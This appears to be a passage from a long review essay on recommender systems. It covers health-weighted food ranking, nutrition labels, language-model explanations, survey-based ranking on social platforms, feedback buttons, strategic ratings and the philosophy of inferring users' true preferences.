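| 0.02 | 0.11 | 97.0% | 1.97 |
| 0.05 | 0.23 | 96.9% | 3.85 |
| 0.1 | 0.38 | 96.9% | 4.80 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 92.6% | 4.92 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 82.1% | 4.96 |
| 1 | 0.86 | 65.1% | 5.04 |

Raising the weight on health to 0.1 produces nearly all of the health gain, with almost no loss of accuracy. Above that, accuracy drops sharply and health barely improves, which Starke and colleagues attribute to the limited supply of healthy recipes. They describe a weight of 10–15% as small, but on a common scale it is between 38% and 47%, so the designers would be weighting health nearly as much as taste.

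The accuracy figures also make the results look better than they are, because the test counts any recipe the user rated 4 or 5 stars as a success, and 87% of ratings were that high. Replacing the woman's five-star burger with her four-star salad would not lower the measured accuracy, although she likes the burger better. Trattner and Elsweiler did find some loss of accuracy with their stricter measure.

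The health score is flawed too, because it ignores salt and lets one nutrient make up for another. A sorbet of sugar, water and lemon juice would get 5 points for fat, 5 for saturated fat and −5 for sugar. Its total of 5 is slightly better than the average score of recipes in the lists re-ranked with a weight of 0.1. Any flaw in a health score carries over into the rankings that use it, and a heavier weight increases the effect.

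### A heavy weight in a staff restaurant

In *An Explanation Interface for Healthy Food Recommendations in a Real-Life Workplace Deployment*, De Croon, Segovia-Lizano and colleagues (2025) showed a health-weighted ranking to people ordering lunch, whereas the test on old ratings involved no users. After two smaller trials, they ran their app for seven weeks in early 2022 with 136 employees of a pharmaceutical company.

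The app ranked the day's 10 to 20 meals by a weighted score. Nutrition counted for 65%, similarity to the employee's past orders and likes for 25%, and popularity among similar employees for 10%. To score nutrition, the app used a questionnaire about what each employee usually ate and favoured meals that supplied what they lacked. For example, fibre-rich meals would move up for someone who ate too little fibre.

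A weight of 0.65 is far above the threshold in the burger example. If the app's scores had the same scale, the salad would beat the burger by 0.87 to 0.48. The burger would need a lead in liking of 1.3 points to stay ahead of the salad, but the scale spans only 1 point, so no user could like the burger enough to keep it there.

Participants placed 1,031 orders, some of them simulated because pandemic restrictions kept people away from the office. Only 41 of the 136 participants stayed to the end and completed the final questionnaires. Of these, 32 understood why the app recommended what it did, but only 22 thought the recommendations matched their food preferences. If everyone who dropped out had disliked the recommendations, only 16% of all participants would have been satisfied. The true figure is probably higher, since people drop out of such studies for many reasons.

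Participants also complained about repetitive advice. The app skipped meals it had recommended in the previous three days, but nutritional shortfalls such as low fibre intake lasted longer than that, so it kept recommending similar meals. Filters for allergies and dietary preferences further reduced an already small selection.

It is unclear whether anyone ate better. According to questionnaires before and after the trial, the number of participants who relied on potatoes, rice and pasta for their carbohydrates fell from six to three, while the number who relied on fats and spreads for their fat rose from seven to ten. These are tiny changes among the most motivated participants, and De Croon and colleagues had no comparison group.

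### Labels

Nutrition labels show people what is in the food without changing the ranking. *Nudging Towards Health?* (2022) describes an online experiment in which 600 people each used one of six versions of a recipe recommender. The recommendations were either personalised or not, and had no label, traffic-light labels, or a Nutri-Score, which grades a food's nutritional quality from A to E.

People chose healthier recipes when the recommendations were not personalised, which fits the finding that recommenders exaggerate existing tastes. With personalised recommendations, the labels made choosing easier, which is a benefit but doesn't necessarily lead to healthier choices.

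A follow-up experiment looked at how the recommender learns about its users. *The Interplay between Food Knowledge, Nudges, and Preference Elicitation Methods* (El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues, 2023) analysed the choices of 306 people, who each picked one recipe from a list of ten. Some had told the recommender only which of several random recipes they liked best, while others had answered questions about their weight, eating goals, sleep, mood, exercise and cooking. Some participants also saw traffic-light labels or a full nutrition table.

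The questionnaire affected how healthy the chosen recipes were, but the traffic-light labels "only helped marginally", so the information a recommender has about a person may matter more than the labels it shows under the recipes.

The questionnaire is useful only if the recommender applies the answers correctly. The rules printed in the paper assign higher-calorie recipes to people who want to lose weight and lower-calorie ones to people who want to gain it. This is probably a misprint, because the rules for body mass index are in the right direction. If the software followed the printed rules, however, the woman who told her app she wanted to lose weight would have been given higher-calorie recipes.

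### Explanations

An explanation can help people interpret the figures on a label, for example by pointing out that one recipe has less fat than another. In an online experiment from 2023, 502 Americans chose a healthy recipe, a popular one or neither for each of a first course, a second course and a dessert. They picked the healthy recipe 38% of the time without any explanation, 43% with a separate explanation for each recipe, and 51% with an explanation that compared the two. The difference between 38% and 43% could be due to chance.

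Comparisons of nutrients, health risks and popularity all worked well, even though the popularity comparisons usually pointed out that the healthy recipe was less popular. Part of the effect may therefore come from prompting people to stop and compare at all. More than half of the participants also wanted to lose weight, so many of the explanations reminded people of a goal they already had.

A second experiment showed 504 people each pair of recipes twice in a row, first without an explanation and then with one comparing the two recipes. The healthier choice became more common only for first courses. For desserts, explaining the health benefits made people less likely to choose the healthier option. People may be reluctant to change a choice they have just made, so this design probably understates the effect of an explanation shown from the start. Still, the results suggest that the gain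 from 38% to 51% won't appear everywhere.

Language models can write such texts for each user and recipe. In *Nudging Healthy Choices*, El Majjodi, Starke and colleagues (2025) showed 240 people six personalised recipes, three healthy and three less healthy, and asked each person to pick one. A quarter of the participants saw plain recipes. The others saw recipes with traffic-light labels, a short explanation written by GPT-3.5 Turbo, or six hashtags from the same model, such as "#LowCalorie".

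All three additions led to healthier choices. Labels and explanations each improved the average FSA score of the chosen recipe by about 1.1 points, roughly a one-colour change on one nutrient. Hashtags improved it by about 0.7 points. The differences between the three were not statistically significant, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a language model to traffic-light labels. Participants also rated the hashtags clearly less useful than the labels.

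Labels did much better here than in the two earlier experiments. El Majjodi and colleagues acknowledge the conflict with the 2022 results and call for more research on when labels work. Labels are easier to compare across six recipes than across ten, which may explain part of the difference from the 2023 experiment.

The language model's "explanations" are better described as persuasion. Its instructions were to convince the user to prepare the recipe if it was healthy and to avoid it if it wasn't. They included the user's eating goal to help persuade her, but the verdict on the recipe was already fixed. The paper's sample text praises a 142-kilocalorie dish of collard greens as ideal for people with, among other things, "a goal to gain weight". A user with that goal who believed the text would be worse off by her own standard. A traffic-light label can't mislead her in this way because it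 makes no statement about what is good for her in particular.

### Better photographs for leaner dishes

Another method replaces a dish with a similar but healthier one that looks more appealing. Elsweiler and colleagues first checked whether such replacements exist. In the Allrecipes collection, each recipe had on average 116 others with very similar ingredients, and half of these pairs differed by at least one point in FSA score. A collection needs about 555 recipes to offer one close match for a typical dish, so a big recipe site can easily provide replacements, but a restaurant that offers 15 meals a day may have none.

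They then trained a model on Allrecipes ratings to predict which of two similar recipes people would prefer, using only properties of the photographs such as brightness, contrast and colourfulness. A second model used the ten best predictors of any kind, including popularity. For the final experiment they selected pairs that differed greatly in fat and in which one of the models predicted that people would prefer the lower-fat recipe. About 135 people each judged 16 pairs.

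Participants chose the leaner recipe 62.2% of the time, and 65.2% of the time when the photograph model selected the pair. In the earlier experiments with similar pairs, people on average preferred the fattier recipe. The two recipes in a pair typically differed by 8.4 grams of fat per 100 grams, which in an average portion is about 16% of the recommended daily limit.

The experiment shows that a dish's appearance can outweigh the appeal of fat. But the researchers selected pairs in which the leaner dish already had an advantage, so the result doesn't show that a good photograph can make people choose any healthy recipe. The same model could just as easily be used to select fatty dishes with tempting pictures.

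The photograph-based pairs worked equally well on vegetarians, who picked the lower-fat recipe 65.1% of the time. Some of them were choosing between two meat dishes, neither of which they would have eaten. Choices in such an experiment may therefore be weak evidence of what people want to eat.

### From a choice on a screen to a diet

The methods compare as follows.

| Method | Did choices become healthier? | Did satisfaction fall? | Did the effect last? |
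|---|---|---|---|
| Re-ranking of old ratings | The lists did, but nobody chose from them | Not measured | Not measured |
| Health-weighted ranking in a staff restaurant | Unclear, as there was no comparison group | 19 of the 41 who finished did not say the meals matched their tastes | Unclear after seven weeks, when most participants had left |
| Nutrition labels | Marginally in 2023, clearly in 2025 | No sign of it, and personalised choices became easier | Not measured |
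| Comparative explanations | Yes in one experiment, only for first courses in the other | Not measured | Not measured |
| Explanations by a language model | Yes | No sign of it | Not measured |
| Hashtags by a language model | Yes, perhaps by less | No sign of it | Not measured |
| Similar dishes chosen for their appeal | Yes | Not measured | Not measured |

There is little evidence on satisfaction, but it mildly favours labels. In the 2025 experiment, people who saw labels understood the recipes better, and people who understood the recipes better were more satisfied with their choice. Users of the staff restaurant's app were the least satisfied, but that app also gave health the most weight and ran the longest. People may be less satisfied when they eat healthy lunches repeatedly than when they pick a single healthy recipe on a screen.

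Six of the seven studies with human participants, including Starke and colleagues' experiment with photographs and list positions, recorded hypothetical choices, so participants didn't have to buy, cook or eat anything. The 2023 label experiment and the language-model experiment recorded only one choice per person. Only the staff-restaurant study recorded orders, and some of those were simulated. *Integrating Digital Food Nudges and Recommender Systems* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that the direct influence of recommenders on healthier choices "remains limited", though it considers nudges promising.

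None of these studies measured whether people eat more later to compensate, and the savings are small enough that doing so could cancel them. In the experiment by Elsweiler and colleagues, switching to the leaner recipe would save about 11 grams of fat in an average portion. If nothing else in the dish changes, that is about 100 kilocalories, roughly the amount in two biscuits.

Suppose an explanation persuades 13 more people in 100 to choose the healthier dish, as the comparative one did at its best, and each switch saves 100 kilocalories. The saving then averages 13 kilocalories a meal across everyone who sees the explanation, assuming nobody eats more later to compensate. This could still be worthwhile for a company with millions of customers, because changing the screen costs little. For the woman who wants to lose weight, it would make a difference only if she were among the 13 and kept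 switching night after night.

### What delivery apps would need

The experiments used recipe sites and a staff restaurant, and their results may not carry over to delivery apps. A recipe site has thousands of dishes with known ingredients, whereas a delivery app can list only what nearby restaurants cook, often without ingredient data. *Shaping a healthier digital food environment in Malaysia* cites a finding that 65% of common foods and 79% of common drinks on the country's delivery platforms were less healthy, and notes that nutrition labels are often missing or incomplete.

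Re-ranking can still fill the top of a screen with foods from the remaining third, provided the app can identify them. Even the staff restaurant, which worked directly with the researchers, had trouble doing this because its records listed items such as Bolognese sauce without their ingredients, and portion sizes were unknown.

Surveys suggest that some customers would welcome help finding healthy food. In *Healthy food and determinants of food choice on online food delivery applications*, 63.4% of 675 respondents said they often had difficulty finding healthy choices on the apps. But only about a quarter reported looking for them, and a third favoured paying more.

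*Food choice determinants and perceptions of healthy eating and food safety* shows a similar mixture among app users in Saudi Arabia. While 58.9% said they actively sought healthy options when ordering, 78.5% named fast food among their preferred foods, and 82.8% cited price as a reason for their choices. Many users evidently seek healthy options and also like fast food, like the woman with her burgers and her weight goal. A healthier ranking that promotes expensive salads would probably fail with most of these users.

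A delivery company could test whether a healthier ranking changes what people buy by showing it to a random group of customers and comparing their orders with everyone else's. If 38% of orders were healthy to begin with, reliably detecting a rise to 40% would take about 9,300 customers in each group, with one order each, which is a small number for a large company. The company should also count the customers who leave the app without ordering. If people who wanted less healthy food left, the healthy share of orders would rise even if nobody had switched to a healthier meal.

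### How much each method leaves to the user

These methods can be arranged by how much they leave to the user:

1. Information, such as a traffic-light label, adds facts that she can use or ignore.
2. An explanation adds a reason for choosing one dish over another.
3. Presentation, such as a better photograph, makes one dish more tempting without giving a reason.
4. A default order, which re-ranking changes, decides what she sees before she starts looking.
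5. Removal takes the dish away.

These methods can be ordered only roughly by how free they leave users. The persuasive text that the language model wrote counts as an explanation, but it gives only one side of the case, and users don't see the instruction behind it. An openly announced re-ranking might leave them freer. The staff restaurant's app told people that their recommendations were "65% influenced" by their nutritional profile, so they at least knew which way it was pushing them. Photographs are harder to resist by reflection, because people often don't realise that a photograph has swayed them.

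Re-ranking also becomes more intrusive as the list gets longer. In a restaurant with 15 meals, putting the burger last makes the woman scroll for a few seconds. In an app with 5,000 dishes and ten places on the first screen, the same change hides the burger from anyone who doesn't search for it by name, so for customers who only browse, it is nearly the same as removing it.

Even removing foods can respect a user's wishes if she asks for it. The staff restaurant's app let employees exclude foods based on 34 allergies and 31 other preferences, from halal to caffeine, and some wanted more options. One person was allergic to tomatoes and couldn't find them on the list. The objection to removal is much stronger when the company decides for everyone, because the retired cook who has knowingly chosen his burgers would lose them too.

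Public support seems to weaken as interventions become more intrusive. *Consumers' Perceptions of Healthy Food Availability in Online Food Delivery Applications* asked 290 Malaysian university students which changes they would welcome on delivery apps. Most approved of nutritional information (91.7%) and promotions for healthy food (83.8%). Only 43.1% wanted the apps to limit unhealthy choices and replace them with healthier ones, even though 85.9% said they intended to order healthy food in future.

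## Ranking by what users say they want

A dinner app that ranks by a health score has to decide for its customers how much health should count. It could ask them instead. A customer who wants to lose weight would then see more salads because she asked for help, and one who prefers burgers would keep seeing them. Most of the evidence on this approach comes from social media. Companies there survey some users about individual posts and use the answers to rank posts for everyone. They also give each user buttons and settings to adjust their own feed.

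### From a few answers to everyone's ranking

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a one-day workshop whose 18 participants represented seven large platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms already used surveys about individual items. The method has three steps:

1. The platform shows a small random sample of users a question about one item, such as "Is this post worth your time?"
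2. Engineers train a model on the answers, so that it can predict what any user would say about any item.
3. They add the predicted answer to the ranking formula with a weight of its own, alongside the predicted clicks and comments.

The random sample matters because a small share of users accounts for most clicks, and people who open the settings aren't typical either.

Suppose that, for one order in a hundred, the dinner app asks the customer the next morning whether she is glad she ordered the dish. Its model uses the answers to predict that the woman has a 40% chance of being glad she ordered the burger and an 80% chance of being glad she ordered the salad. If the app gives this prediction a weight of *w*, the burger scores 0.6 + 0.4*w* and the salad scores 0.4 + 0.8*w*, so the app ranks the salad first when *w* exceeds 0.5.

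A real model would probably make less extreme predictions. One platform at the workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions explained about 4% of the variation. A model this weak predicts something close to the average answer. If it put the two chances at 56% and 64%, *w* would have to exceed 2.5 before the salad moved up. The woman's own answers would hardly help, because if she orders 200 dinners a year, the app asks her about two of them. Its predictions for her depend almost entirely on other people's answers, and they reflect her wish to lose weight only if engineers also include that goal in the model's inputs.

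Weak predictions can still improve a feed that draws on a large pool of posts. If a platform ranked 500 posts by predicted answer alone and showed the top ten, a correlation of 0.2 between predicted and true answers would raise the average true answer by about half a standard deviation, assuming both follow a bell curve. The gain would be uneven, since several platforms found that the same model performed differently across topics such as cats and politics.

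How the company words the question affects what the ranking favours. Workshop participants often got quite different answers to "Do you like this post?" and "Is this post good for the world?" They also had trouble getting answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale, which is why one YouTube survey ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

Cunningham and colleagues note that a company can try out survey wordings until it finds an innocuous question whose answers it can use to justify a more controversial intervention. They cite former Facebook employees who said the company chose its "good for the world" question because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A ranking built on such a question follows the company's own standard of quality, even though the answers come from users.

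### Satisfaction and usage on large platforms

Two results from Facebook suggest that these signals can change what people see. In a 15-day test in 2020, the company used predicted answers to the "worth your time" question to rank political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A 2022 analysis covered a model that predicted dislike from small negative signals, such as a click on the X in the corner of a post. Ranking with this model raised the "worth your time" survey measure by 3.3% and reduced viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

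Satisfaction with a platform as a whole is much harder to improve. Facebook's 2018 formula, which was meant to favour friends and family, increased the number of users reporting the highest level of satisfaction by 0.5%. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between those who had the new formula and those who had gone six months without it. One platform concluded that "a narrow scope works". A company can reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, for example, but it will struggle to make people happier with their lives.

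There is little evidence on whether people keep using a platform that ranks by survey answers. The workshop paper's abstract lists these surveys among the signals that can increase retention. In the body, several platforms report that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but Cunningham and colleagues say they know of no clear public evidence. A correlation also doesn't show whether better posts kept people on the platform or loyal users give more favorable answers.

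### An experiment with ideal preferences

An experiment outside the platforms directly measured the trade-off between clicks and satisfaction. In *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023) first had 898 people rate 52 social media posts that linked to news articles. For each article, participants said how much they *actually* wanted to read it, how much they would *ideally* want to, how likely they were to read it now, and how likely they were to save it for later. The researchers trained one set of models to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal ones, using only the "now" and "later" answers about other articles.

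In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated 42 posts and then received a recommendation for one of ten further articles. The researchers randomly assigned each person to get the article with the highest predicted actual preference, the one with the highest predicted ideal preference, or a random one. Both kinds of personalised recommendation beat the random one on every measure. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people for whom the actual-preference and ideal-preference models selected different articles.

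| Measure | Ranked by actual preference | Ranked by ideal preference |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read the recommended article | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it (seven-point scale) | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Felt better off after reading it | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay for the service per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

The models for ideal preferences more often recommended personal finance tips, while those for actual preferences more often recommended a story about a paternity scandal. People enjoyed the "ideal" articles less but felt better off for having read them.

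Khambatta and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as "somewhat fewer clicks", but it comes to almost a quarter. The alternative to the recommended article was a random one from the same ten, so 60% of the people who were offered their supposed ideal preferred to take their chances. (Everyone had to read the recommended article in the end, and the benefits were similar for those who had turned it down.)

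A company would need 30% more visits to make up for the lost clicks. Participants rated themselves more likely to use the service again, by 0.18 points out of seven, but the study did not test whether they would.

The researchers also chose the ten articles because they produced large gaps between actual and ideal preferences. On an ordinary feed, where the two often agree, the average benefit and loss of clicks would both be smaller. The models were fairly crude. Their top pick was among a person's real top three at least 55% of the time, compared with 30% by chance. A platform with better data could probably improve on this.

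### Whether the buttons work

Buttons such as "Not interested" let users correct their own feeds without waiting for a survey. The best-known test of these buttons is Mozilla's *Does this button work?* (Ricks and McCrosky, 2022), a study of YouTube with 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension.

The extension added a "Stop Recommending" button to YouTube. Mozilla randomly assigned volunteers to six groups. In four of them, the button sent YouTube one of the site's own feedback signals. In a placebo group it sent nothing, and the sixth group saw no button. The researchers then counted how often YouTube recommended videos similar to the ones people had rejected. Compared with the placebo, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of these recommendations, removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, "Dislike" prevented 12%, and "Not interested" prevented 11%.

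Mozilla's own figures show that the buttons had an effect, although a small one for the two most obvious buttons. This contradicts Mozilla's statement that the many participants who felt the buttons changed nothing were right. "Don't recommend channel" probably did best because similar videos often come from the same channel. Unwanted videos could also return. One user removed a video about a grandmother who ate raw cookie dough from their history, and three months later YouTube was still recommending similar medical horror stories.

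*When 'For You' Isn't For You* (Kaplan, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a more recent test on TikTok, found a much larger effect. The study copied one automated account's viewing history to several others by replaying its network traffic. Because these accounts started with identical histories, any later difference in their feeds came from their new behaviour or from chance. After building up an interest in cooking, some accounts kept watching cooking videos, which made up 30.5% of their next 200 videos. The share was 16% for accounts that skipped cooking videos and 4.75% for those that marked each one "Not interested", about the same as for an account with no history.

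This took only about nine or ten presses of the button per account, because cooking videos made up 4.75% of each account's run of 200. But TikTok puts the button in the Share menu or behind a long press, so many users may not know about it. Kaplan and colleagues also point out that real users have wider interests and send more kinds of signals than the test accounts did.

In the next phase, some accounts began watching the unwanted topic again. The researchers counted a relapse if one of these accounts then received significantly more of the topic than a twin that kept rejecting it.

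| Topic | Share of the feed while the account watched it | Share for an account with no interests | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not interested" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 44.5% | 8.5% | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 38% | 1.5% | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 44.5% | 1.5% | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

"Not interested" therefore offered some protection, with 5 relapses in 15 runs compared with 11 after skipping. Not every relapse is clearly a fault. A man who asked for less betting content and now watches it again may have changed his mind, in which case the feed is right to show it to him. But his viewing history would look the same if he were trying to quit gambling, and then the feed would have dropped his request when he most needed it.

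Most platforms at the workshop said that only a few percent of people use such controls, not counting the follow button. One platform reported that making a control more visible raised participation by up to a factor of ten.

Defaults matter even more. According to an internal Meta document quoted in a court case, 0.72% of people hid their like counts when the company displayed them by default, but 35% left them hidden when hiding was the default. Neither figure shows how many people prefer hidden counts, because most users seem to keep the default.

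### Feeds made to order

Buttons let users reject things but give them little way to say what they want instead. Several platforms have recently added controls that let them do this. In December 2025, Instagram announced "Your Algorithm", which shows users the topics Instagram has inferred they care about and lets them type in topics they want to see more or less of. The feature first covered Instagram's short videos and expanded to the Explore page in April 2026, according to the company's *Introducing a new way to see and control your algorithm* (2025, since updated). Search Engine Land noted that TikTok already had a similar tool, Manage Topics.

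On Threads, Meta's text-based network, users can adjust their feeds by writing a post that begins "Dear Algo" and says in plain language what they want to see more or less of, for example during a live basketball game. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) describes these requests as temporary, and Engadget's *Meta turned Threads algorithm complaints into an official feature* reports that they last three days.

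Describing a good feed is difficult. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 400 people describe in writing a feed they would like. Half of them then answered a language model's questions about the feed's purpose, topics and tone. The other half wrote a second description using written instructions that covered similar points. Each participant then rated two feeds of posts from the social network Bluesky side by side, one built from their first description and the other from their second attempt.

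Among people who had gone through the interview, 48% preferred the feed it produced, 29% preferred the feed from their own first description, and 23% had no preference. With written instructions instead of an interview, the split was about even, at 33% for the second feed and 28% for the first. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the first feed. One participant had asked for very funny videos but turned out to want political satire.

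Participants who had gone through the interview also gave lower ratings even to posts chosen using their first description, perhaps because they now had a clearer idea of what they wanted. The interview sometimes produced descriptions that were too specific. A *Star Wars* fan got less *Star Wars* from the interview feed, probably because few posts met all the extra conditions. Other participants found the feed repetitive.

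The experiment compared two feeds built from instructions, and participants judged them in a single session of about 40 minutes. It therefore doesn't show whether people would prefer either feed to one ranked by engagement, or whether they would keep using it. Some people do want custom feeds. Popowski and colleagues report that Bluesky users can choose from tens of thousands of them, some with tens of thousands of users. But people who look for a custom feed are unusual. Participants at the 2023–24 workshop thought language models might make controls more flexible, but doubted that users who rarely press a button would write whole sentences.

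### Why a stated want can mislead

When asked what they want, people may describe the person they would like to be, or the person they would like others to see. Khambatta and colleagues' first study contains a hint of this. Choosing an article for each person, instead of giving everyone the overall favourite, raised the rating for actual preference by 6.6 points out of 100 but the rating for ideal preference by only 3.2. One explanation is that people have similar ideas about what they ought to read and answer accordingly. A stated goal is more convincing when people give something up for it, as did the participants in Allcott and colleagues' experiment who set real limits on their own screen time.

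Goals also become outdated. The woman may have set hers in January and dropped it by March without opening the settings again. An app could gradually reduce the goal's weight unless she renews it. Suppose the weight on health starts at 0.4 and halves every four weeks. In the earlier example, the salad ranks above the burger as long as that weight exceeds 2/9, so the burger would return to the top between three and four weeks after she set the goal. The app could ask her just before then whether she still wants help.

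How long a request should last depends on what it is for. Three days suits someone avoiding spoilers for a television series, but the woman would have to repeat her request twice a week. In *Rethinking User Empowerment in AI Recommender System*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) showed 19 people a mock-up with a setting for this, which lets users choose whether recent or long-term behaviour counts for more.

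A system that follows users' instructions may also give them harmful content they ask for. Someone with an eating disorder could type an interest in getting thin into a topic setting. Unless the company blocked the request, she would get pro-anorexia posts more reliably than if the system had to guess her interests from which posts she pauses on. Threads lets people repost someone else's "Dear Algo" request to try it on their own feed, which could spread a bad request as easily as a good one.

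Survey-based ranking is less exposed to this problem because it relies on many people's answers, which also makes it worse at serving a person whose wishes are unusual but harmless.

### Ratings as a strategy

Users who know that a rating will change what they see may treat it as an instruction instead of an honest report. Some also try to influence other users' feeds. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2026) reports a survey of 100 platform users, 32 of whom had deliberately interacted with content, or avoided doing so, for this purpose.

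Fedorova and colleagues analyse such behaviour as a game between users and a recommender that picks up only the strongest patterns in a table of ratings. In a small invented example, eight customers rate burgers 1 and tofu 0, and two customers rate tofu 1 and burgers 0. The strength of each pattern (its singular value) is the square root of the number of people who share it, so it is 2.83 for burgers and 1.41 for tofu. If the system ignores any pattern weaker than 1.5, it learns nothing about the two tofu eaters and has no basis for showing them tofu rather than burgers.

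Now suppose four of the burger eaters each give tofu a rating of 0.5, although they don't care for it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to 1.52, so the system keeps it and starts recommending tofu to the two people who want it. The four still get burgers, because they rated burgers higher. If they rated tofu too high, the system would mistake them for tofu eaters.

Untruthful ratings can therefore make some users better off without hurting anyone else. Fedorova and colleagues show that the platform can also gain, because its recommendations improve and it records more interactions. Using data from the book site Goodreads, they also simulated a campaign in which 80% of the readers who mainly liked popular books added niche titles to their records. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, while overall accuracy hardly changed.

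Cunningham and colleagues also describe users who misuse reports and blocks to push content down for everyone else. Some platforms respond by capping the influence of these signals or by scoring each user's trustworthiness. Random surveys are harder to manipulate because users can't volunteer to take them.

### Ranking by what users are glad of later

Many of these difficulties arise because people have to say in advance what they want. A system could instead ask them afterwards whether an item was worth it, and rank by the predicted answer. Griffith's *The Surprising Power and Complexity of Aligned Recommendations* discusses a similar proposal from the research group Forethought, which, in Griffith's summary, worries about systems optimised for "you clicked" rather than "you're glad you clicked".

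The dinner app does a simple version of this when it asks the woman about her order the next morning. She only has to judge a meal she has eaten, not foresee which burgers she will regret or describe her ideal diet, and the model learns to predict that judgement. Unlike a box marked "lose weight", her answers can show, for example, that she is content with two burgers a week but regrets the other four.

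The choice of question still matters. After reading, Khambatta and colleagues' participants said they had *liked* the "actual" articles more but felt *better off* with the "ideal" ones. Both answers are judgements in hindsight, but they support opposite rankings. The delay before asking also matters. The participants answered within minutes, and nobody asked them a month later whether the personal finance tips had been useful.

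Such a system also learns only about things people chose. The app can ask the woman whether she was glad she ordered the burger, but it can't learn whether she would have been happier with the salad unless it sometimes shows her the salad. And a recommender that plans ahead could improve its score by changing what people are glad they chose. For example, someone who has spent a year in an angry political feed may sincerely endorse every post in it.

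### What companies stand to lose

The main practical objection is that companies have little reason to rank by what users say they want. Khambatta and colleagues acknowledge that their method reduces engagement, which current business models profit from, and suggest that policymakers may need to change the incentives. Griffith gives the extreme case of a job site that measures success by return visits. Its ideal recommendation would count as a failure, because the user would not need another one.

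Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys, so the objection is too strong if it means that companies will ignore stated preferences altogether. But a profit-seeking company will probably give the answers only as much weight as helps its business, even if users would be better off with more. Facebook, for example, weakened its "bad for the world" model when people opened the app less often.

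Companies may also underestimate how much they would benefit from giving more weight to what users say they want, because the losses come before the gains. This delay has appeared with quality scores, which come from paid raters and classifiers. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had risen above that of a comparison group. When Facebook removed some quality scores from its ranking for a random group of users, their activity was higher after one month but lower after two years. According to Cunningham and colleagues, companies typically decide whether to launch a change using experiments that run for one or two weeks.

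## Whether a system can find a user's true preference

Suppose the company behind the dinner app didn't care about losing orders and wanted only to give the woman what she really wants. It has her orders, her star ratings, her weight goal and her answers from the morning after. On Friday at eight she orders a burger. It seems that the order must be either a lapse or part of the life she wants, and that a good enough system could find out which. People who would move the salad up and people who would leave the burger on top both assume this, since each side claims to serve her real preference.

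### From choices to preferences

The economist Amartya Sen argued in the 1970s that nobody can infer a person's preferences from actions alone. Brown gives the example of a smoker lighting a cigarette. An onlooker can't tell whether he is enjoying a well-earned reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. Sen thought that economists also needed introspection and discussion to learn what people prefer.

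More data of the same kind doesn't help, and a standard formula shows why. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues explain in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), machine learning researchers commonly assume that a person chooses an option with a probability proportional to

exp(*β* × *U*),

where *U* is the value she expects from the option and *β* is how reliably she picks what she values more. For the woman, six burgers to four salads means that

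*β* × (*U* of the burger − *U* of the salad) = ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41.

If *β* is 1, she values the burger 0.41 units more than the salad. If *β* is 0.1, she values it about 4 units more but chooses carelessly. If *β* is −1, she values the *salad* 0.41 units more and tends to pick whatever she likes less. All three descriptions predict the same orders. Another thousand evenings of orders would measure the 0.41 more precisely but wouldn't show how to split it into *β* and the difference in value. We reject the third description because of what we know about people in general, not because of anything in the order log.

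*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2023) compares finding a user's true preference to using sonar. A submarine commander has only the return times of sound waves, and needs a theory of how sound travels through water to turn them into distances. Similarly, a system needs a theory of how wants produce behaviour to infer what users want from what they do. Without one, a smart pantry will order larger bags of Doritos after its owner empties a few small ones, which is the same mistake as refilling the party guest's bowl of chips.

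One weakness of the comparison with sonar is that a person may have no settled preference behind her choices, whereas the object that sonar detects is certainly there.

### Desires about desires

One candidate for the settled preference comes from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. People have desires about their own desires. The woman wants a burger, and she may wish that she didn't. Frankfurt calls that wish a second-order desire, and he thinks people's actions are fully their own when they act on desires they want to have. Brown treats this agreement between desires and second-order desires as one part of being authentic. His example is a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents. She wants to be a lawyer enough to turn up every day, but she doesn't endorse that desire, because she would rather be a painter.

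Brown argues that social media recommenders work against second-order desires by design, since clicks and viewing time are poor evidence of them. By this standard, the woman's Friday burger is a lapse if she wishes she didn't want it, but not if she likes being someone who has a burger on Fridays.

However, a second-order desire can come from outside a person, just like any other desire. The woman's wish to be thinner may come from advertisements, while her love of burgers is her own. Brown partly answers this objection by making self-understanding part of authenticity too, so that people also need to know which desires suit them. But he accepts that some of these desires form only when somebody asks. For example, the lawyer might start wanting to paint only after a colleague asks whether she always saw herself practising law.

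A system may not be able to find a user's true preference by asking, because the question itself may create the preference. If a dinner app asks "Would you like to eat fewer burgers?", the question may create the desire that the app then tries to satisfy. A question about enjoying food without guilt might create the opposite desire.

### From preferences to welfare

Satisfying a preference may not be good for a person, even if she fully endorses it. *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) discusses the philosopher Daniel Hausman's view that a preference is an overall comparison that takes in everything a person considers relevant, which can include other people. If a woman orders pizza because her son loves it, she prefers the pizza, but her own dinner may be worse. She may also prefer a salty soup because she falsely believes it is good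 for her blood pressure. Hausman concludes that preferences are often good evidence of welfare, but that welfare doesn't consist in satisfying them.

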